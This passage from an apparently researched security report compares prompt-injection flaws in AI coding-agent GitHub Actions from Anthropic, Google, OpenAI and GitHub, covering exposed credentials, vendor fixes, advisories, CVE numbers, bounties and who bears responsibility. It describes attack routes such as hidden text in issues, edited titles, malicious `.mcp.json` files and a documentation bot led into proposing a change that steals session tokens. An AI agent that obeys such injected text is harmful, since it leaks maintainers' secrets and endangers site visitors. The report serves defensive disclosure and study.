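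| Claude Code Action: open triage | Issue | No one, or a maintainer for a full takeover | Opt-in, used in Anthropic's example | Anthropic key, GITHUB_TOKEN, GitHub App token | About 3 months, in several rounds |
| Claude Code Action: file reading | Issue or comment | No one | Opt-in | Anthropic key | 6 days |
| Claude Code Action: `.mcp.json` | File in a pull request | A maintainer, unless the workflow starts automatically | Default | All the workflow's secrets | Up to 40 days |
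| Claude Code Action: label cutoff | Comment by a triage collaborator | A maintainer who adds a label | Label trigger, included in Anthropic's example | Write access to the repository | None confirmed by August 24, 2026 |
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | No one | Opt-in change of trigger | Anthropic key, GITHUB_TOKEN | Partial fix only |
| codex-action | Issue or pull request | No one | Opt-in | GITHUB_TOKEN; OpenAI key if a second setting is weak | No known change to the setting |
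| AI Inference with GitHub tools | Issue | No one | Opt-in | Data the supplied token can read | No known change to the setting |
| Copilot coding agent | Hidden text in an issue | A maintainer who assigns the issue | Default | Copilot's tokens, secrets in its environment | None known |

Flaws in default configurations did not always get the fastest fixes. Anthropic fixed the file-reading tool in six days, though the test that exposed the flaw used an opt-in setting. The edited-title flaw was in every default installation but took 179 days to fix, because Anthropic dealt with comments and descriptions first.

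The figure for `.mcp.json` comes from *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), by the security company Tenable. Tenable reported the flaw on February 12, and Anthropic confirmed on March 24 that it had released a fix.

A quick fix to one workflow doesn't mean that similar workflows are safe. Google fixed the triage workflow in gemini-cli within four days in December 2025, but in April 2026 Pillar's researchers extracted a live key from a similar workflow in google/draco.

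### What each vendor changed

| Kind of change | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default change in code | Folder trust must be explicit; command limits apply under `--yolo` | Later edits filtered; bots rejected; no public run summary; `.mcp.json` restored; file reading limited; `ps` blocked in Security Review | Stronger `drop-sudo`; narrower bot setting; AGENTS.md protected | Safer `pull_request_target` and checkout; safer prompt placeholders in AI Inference |
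| Protection added only when a risky setting is used | None known | Credentials removed from programs Claude starts | None known | None known |
| Corrected example | Triage and assistant workflows; cloud setup script | Restricted `gh` wrapper for triage | Code review workflow | None known |
| Documentation change | Trust guidance | Warnings about hidden text, bots and untrusted pull requests | Advice on AGENTS.md and the order of steps | Token requirements for AI Inference |
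| No known change | | Label cutoff, as of August 24, 2026 | Wildcard in `allow-users` | Copilot's exposed credentials; `enable-github-mcp` |

Default changes vary widely in strength. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, Claude Code Action now restores `.mcp.json` and the `.claude/` folder from the project's own branch before Claude starts. An attacker's copies of those files therefore have no effect. Blocking `ps` in Security Review also changed a default, but it removed only one of many commands that can expose credentials.

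Google's guardrail prompts, which Guan described to SecurityWeek, are harder to classify. Projects that use the standard prompts probably received the guardrails automatically, but the agent's tools did not change.

Only Anthropic tied a protection to a risky setting. When a workflow uses `allowed_non_write_users`, the Action removes many credentials from the programs Claude starts. According to the release notes, copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code-action v1.0.77*, most users did not need to do anything. This sensibly protects people who copied the open triage example without reading the warning about it. But a workflow that admits every bot through `allowed_bots` may also read strangers' text, and it gets no such protection unless it uses `allowed_non_write_users` too.

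Anthropic has also added optional limits that let maintainers cap how many times Claude calls a particular script in one run, or list the people whose comments Claude may read. Code enforces these limits, but like warnings, they help only maintainers who have read about them.

Some fixes protected only the vendor's own repository. Google's December 2025 fix and OpenAI's fix, which runs its two Codex passes in separate jobs, both changed workflow files that users don't install or receive through updates.

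GitHub and OpenAI can reasonably leave `enable-github-mcp` and `allow-users` as they are, since both settings are safe by default. The lack of a known fix for Copilot is harder to justify, because the exposed credentials are part of a system that GitHub runs for every user.

### How fixes reach existing projects

Many workflows refer to an Action by a moving tag such as `v1`, which the vendor points to each new release. These workflows get changed defaults the next time they run. They also get protections tied to a risky setting, if they use that setting.

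A moving tag delivers fixes only if the vendor keeps updating it. According to the GitHub Advisory Database, projects that used Claude Code Action through `v1`, `beta` or `main` had already received the `.mcp.json` fix by June 2026. But OSV, which tracks the flaw through the repository's Git history, lists `beta`, but not `v1`, as affected. If OSV is right, `beta` still pointed to vulnerable code, and the advisory wrongly reassured people using it. Projects on `beta` can avoid this uncertainty by switching to `v1`.

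Projects pinned to an exact version or commit get no code changes until somebody updates the pin. They may also have two versions to check, because the Action and the agent it runs are separate programs. A project that pinned Google's Action but did not set `gemini_cli_version` may still have received the April fix. For Anthropic's products, trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials* recommends at least version 1.0.94 of the Action, which covers RyotaK's findings, and at least version 2.1.128 of Claude Code, which covers the file-reading flaw that Microsoft found.

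Tenable says that Anthropic fixed the `.mcp.json` flaw in version 1.0.78 of the Action, but the advisory lists 1.0.74 as the fixed version, so it is unclear whether a project pinned to 1.0.75 is safe.

A project that copies an example workflow keeps getting new code for the Action if the file refers to it by a moving tag. But the triggers, permissions, prompt and tool list are now in the project's own file, where the vendor can't correct them. A copy of Anthropic's open triage example could therefore receive every improvement to the Action and still let any GitHub user start Claude.

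A default change that breaks a workflow can still prompt maintainers to look at a copied file. Google's April update broke workflows in some projects that relied on automatic folder trust, and Google told users in its advisory to review their workflows before marking the folder as trusted. Maintainers who marked the folder as trusted without that review would have got their workflow running again, possibly with the original exposure.

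Attackers can look for outdated copies too, because anyone can read the workflow files in public repositories. The Hacker News reports that an autonomous bot called HackerBot-Claw probed repositories, including some at Microsoft and Datadog, for badly configured GitHub workflows in late February 2026. It also tried to inject instructions into a Claude-based reviewer through a configuration file, but Claude refused to follow them.

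### Advisories and CVE numbers

Few of these flaws received an advisory or a CVE number. An advisory is a public notice that describes a flaw and usually lists the affected and fixed versions. A CVE number identifies a flaw in a catalog that security tools share.

| Flaw | Severity score | Bounty | Advisory | CVE number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI: folder trust | 10.0 | Not published | April 24, 2026 | CVE-2026-12537, June 2026 |
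| Gemini CLI: command limits ignored | 10.0, scored jointly with folder trust | Not published | April 24, 2026 | None known |
| Gemini CLI: key in a comment | Not published | $1,337 | None | None |
| Claude Code Action: edited title | 7.7 | Not published | None known | None known |
| Claude Code Action: bots and open triage | 7.8 | $4,800 | None known | None |
| Claude Code Action: file reading | Not published | Not published | None known | None |
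| Claude Code Action: `.mcp.json` | 5.3 | Not published | June 10, 2026 | CVE-2026-47751, July 16, 2026 |
| Claude Code Action: label cutoff | 7.5 | Not published | None known | None known |
| Claude Code Security Review | 9.4 | $100 | None | None |
| Copilot coding agent | Not published | $500 | None | None |

Aikido's findings are not in this table because they mostly concerned workflow settings and have no known advisory or CVE number. In June 2026, trackr.live noted that neither RyotaK's nor Microsoft's findings had a CVE number. In late July, a Chinese-language vulnerability index still listed only one CVE number for Claude Code Action, the one for `.mcp.json`.

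Both CVE numbers cover flaws that let files from a pull request run a program without involving the model. These look like traditional software flaws, with a clear cause and a version that fixes them. Prompt injection, by contrast, results from how models behave, and vendors can usually only reduce the risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* partly attributes the missing notices to the lack of an established process for disclosing flaws in AI agents.

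This explanation fits Guan's attack on Gemini fairly well, since Google responded by changing the prompts. It is less convincing for several flaws in Claude Code Action. Approving any account whose name ends in `[bot]` was an ordinary programming error, which Anthropic fixed by adding a check. Fetching a title again after the actor check was a common timing flaw. An attacker still needed prompt injection to exploit either flaw, but an advisory could have named the faulty code and the version that fixed it.

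Many automated scanners compare the names and versions of a project's components with a list of known flaws, so they give no warning about a vulnerable Action that has no advisory. Once the `.mcp.json` flaw had a CVE number, scanner vendors could add it to their databases, as Rapid7 did with *CVE-2026-47751*. Security Review had no numbered releases, but it could still have had an advisory, because OSV can also record affected commits.

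Projects pinned to an old version needed an advisory most. Those on a moving tag got the `.mcp.json` fix automatically, by late March 2026 at the latest. Pinned projects had no advisory until June 10, eleven weeks after Anthropic confirmed the fix to Tenable, and no CVE number until five weeks after that. Vendors sometimes delay an advisory to give users time to update, but maintainers who have pinned a version have little reason to update until they learn of the flaw.

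Maintainers can sometimes judge how urgent an update is from its release notes. In the notes for version 1.0.77, Anthropic explained that a malicious issue could trick Claude into leaking the API key and listed the credentials the Action would now remove. The notes for the bot fix contained only the title of the code change, which did not mention outsiders.

An advisory can identify vulnerable versions of an Action, but a scanner that checks only versions can't detect whether a workflow admits every GitHub user or gives the agent too many tools. It would pass a copied example that uses the newest version of an Action with dangerous settings. Finding those settings requires a tool that reads the workflow file, such as Opengrep with Aikido's rules.

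### Severity ratings and bounties

The largest known bounty was the $4,800 Anthropic paid for RyotaK's findings, which were rated 7.8. Anthropic paid $100 for the Security Review flaw, which had the highest score, 9.4. According to The Next Web, Anthropic asked Guan whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens. After confirming that it could, Anthropic raised the score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid the $100.

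Anthropic may have had good reasons to pay Guan less than RyotaK. RyotaK's attack could have spread through Anthropic's own repository, while Guan's needed a trigger that Anthropic did not recommend. But if that is why Guan was paid less, the 9.4 score left out a condition that was important to anyone using it to decide what to fix first.

RyotaK argues that researchers have too little incentive to study attacks on the software supply chain, the tools and components that other software depends on. The payments here partly support him, given how many projects one compromised Action could affect, but Google and Anthropic did not publish every payment, so the comparison covers only some of the flaws. Even the published figures are easy to miss. The Next Web called Google's payment to Guan undisclosed, while Guan's post, as ThreatCluster reproduces it, gives $1,337.

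Severity ratings also changed when researchers objected. Tenable first received an automated reply on HackerOne that classed its finding as informative and as a configuration issue. Tenable disagreed, and Anthropic reopened the report the same day with a low severity rating. Anthropic raised the rating to medium nine days later and kept it there when Tenable asked for another review. GitHub also closed Guan's Copilot report as informative before reopening it. If either researcher had accepted the first answer, the vendor might have done nothing more.

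The advisory for the unauthorized Cline release rated it low severity. That rating is debatable, since The Next Web reports that the release installed OpenClaw on roughly 4,000 developers' systems in eight hours.

### Whether vendors or maintainers were responsible

Vendors have defended themselves mostly in documentation and in replies to researchers. They say that they warned users about outside text, that they designed some products only for trusted contributors, and that several attacks worked only after maintainers had changed a safe setting. CyberScoop asked OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub about Aikido's findings in December 2025, but its article includes no response from any of them.

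OpenAI's codex-action and GitHub's AI Inference have a strong defense because both keep their risky settings off by default. OpenAI also advises caution about letting people without write access start its Action. Neither vendor's published example combined those settings with text from strangers. OpenAI did open `allow-users` to everyone in its own repository, but it kept the default protection for the API key.

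Maintainers can also introduce risks that aren't in any vendor's examples. Microsoft (2026) found an attack on a fork of a large documentation project, where an AI bot answered every new issue and could open pull requests. Whoever set up the workflow had given the bot far more power than it needed to sort reports. The attacker disguised instructions to the bot as a feature request, and the bot proposed a change that would have stolen visitors' session tokens, which keep them logged in, if anyone had merged and published it. Microsoft's researchers think the attacker was using the fork to test the method.

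The vendors' case is much weaker for flaws in default configurations. Maintainers did not choose to let Claude read an edited title or run programs listed in a stranger's `.mcp.json`. Maintainers who set a short list of allowed commands for Gemini CLI were following Google's advice, but the program ignored the list under `--yolo`.

In October 2025, Anthropic incorrectly stated in its documentation that bots could not trigger the Action by default. They could do so in agent mode until the January fix.

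Anthropic's open triage workflow is the hardest case to assign. Maintainers had to include `allowed_non_write_users`, which Anthropic's security page called risky, but Anthropic's own example included it. In the release notes for version 1.0, Anthropic promoted issue triage and reviews of every pull request and directed users to the examples folder. Maintainers chose to use the example, but Anthropic chose its settings, and RyotaK is right that people who copied the file were following the vendor's instructions.

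Anthropic's claim about Security Review's intended use has a similar problem. The trigger in the example was safe, but Anthropic had advertised automatic reviews of new pull requests and warned against reviewing untrusted ones only after Guan's report.

In the post that ThreatCluster reproduces, Guan argues that an agent needs both secrets and untrusted text to do its job, and that these requirements conflict. For issue triage, the claim about secrets is only partly true. The agent has to read what strangers write, but it doesn't need a GitHub credential to choose a label, as Google's revised workflow shows. It still needs access to a model, but OpenAI's proxy provides that without putting the API key in the agent's environment.

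The conflict is greater for an agent that writes code, because it usually needs to run commands and change the repository. Having a maintainer approve each run helps only if the agent reads the same text the maintainer saw, which depends on the vendor's design. Maintainers decide who has access and what else is on the runner. The Hacker News advises them to limit the secrets in any workflow that reads untrusted text to the Anthropic key and the GITHUB_TOKEN.

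Microsoft leaves much of the remaining work to maintainers and says the controls they need already exist. It recommends narrow permissions, a separate key for each workflow and monitoring for unusual use. This advice is useful, but Microsoft isn't a neutral party, because it owns GitHub and also recommends the design of GitHub's Agentic Workflows. Its own test also shows that maintainers can't do all of this work, since they would have had to study Claude Code's internals to know that the file-reading tool could still reach the API key.

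An acknowledgement setting drafted in Anthropic's repository in January 2026 would have made a dangerous choice harder to overlook without preventing it. Anthropic's stated reason, in the commit message, was that the existing code let everyone in "with only a warning".
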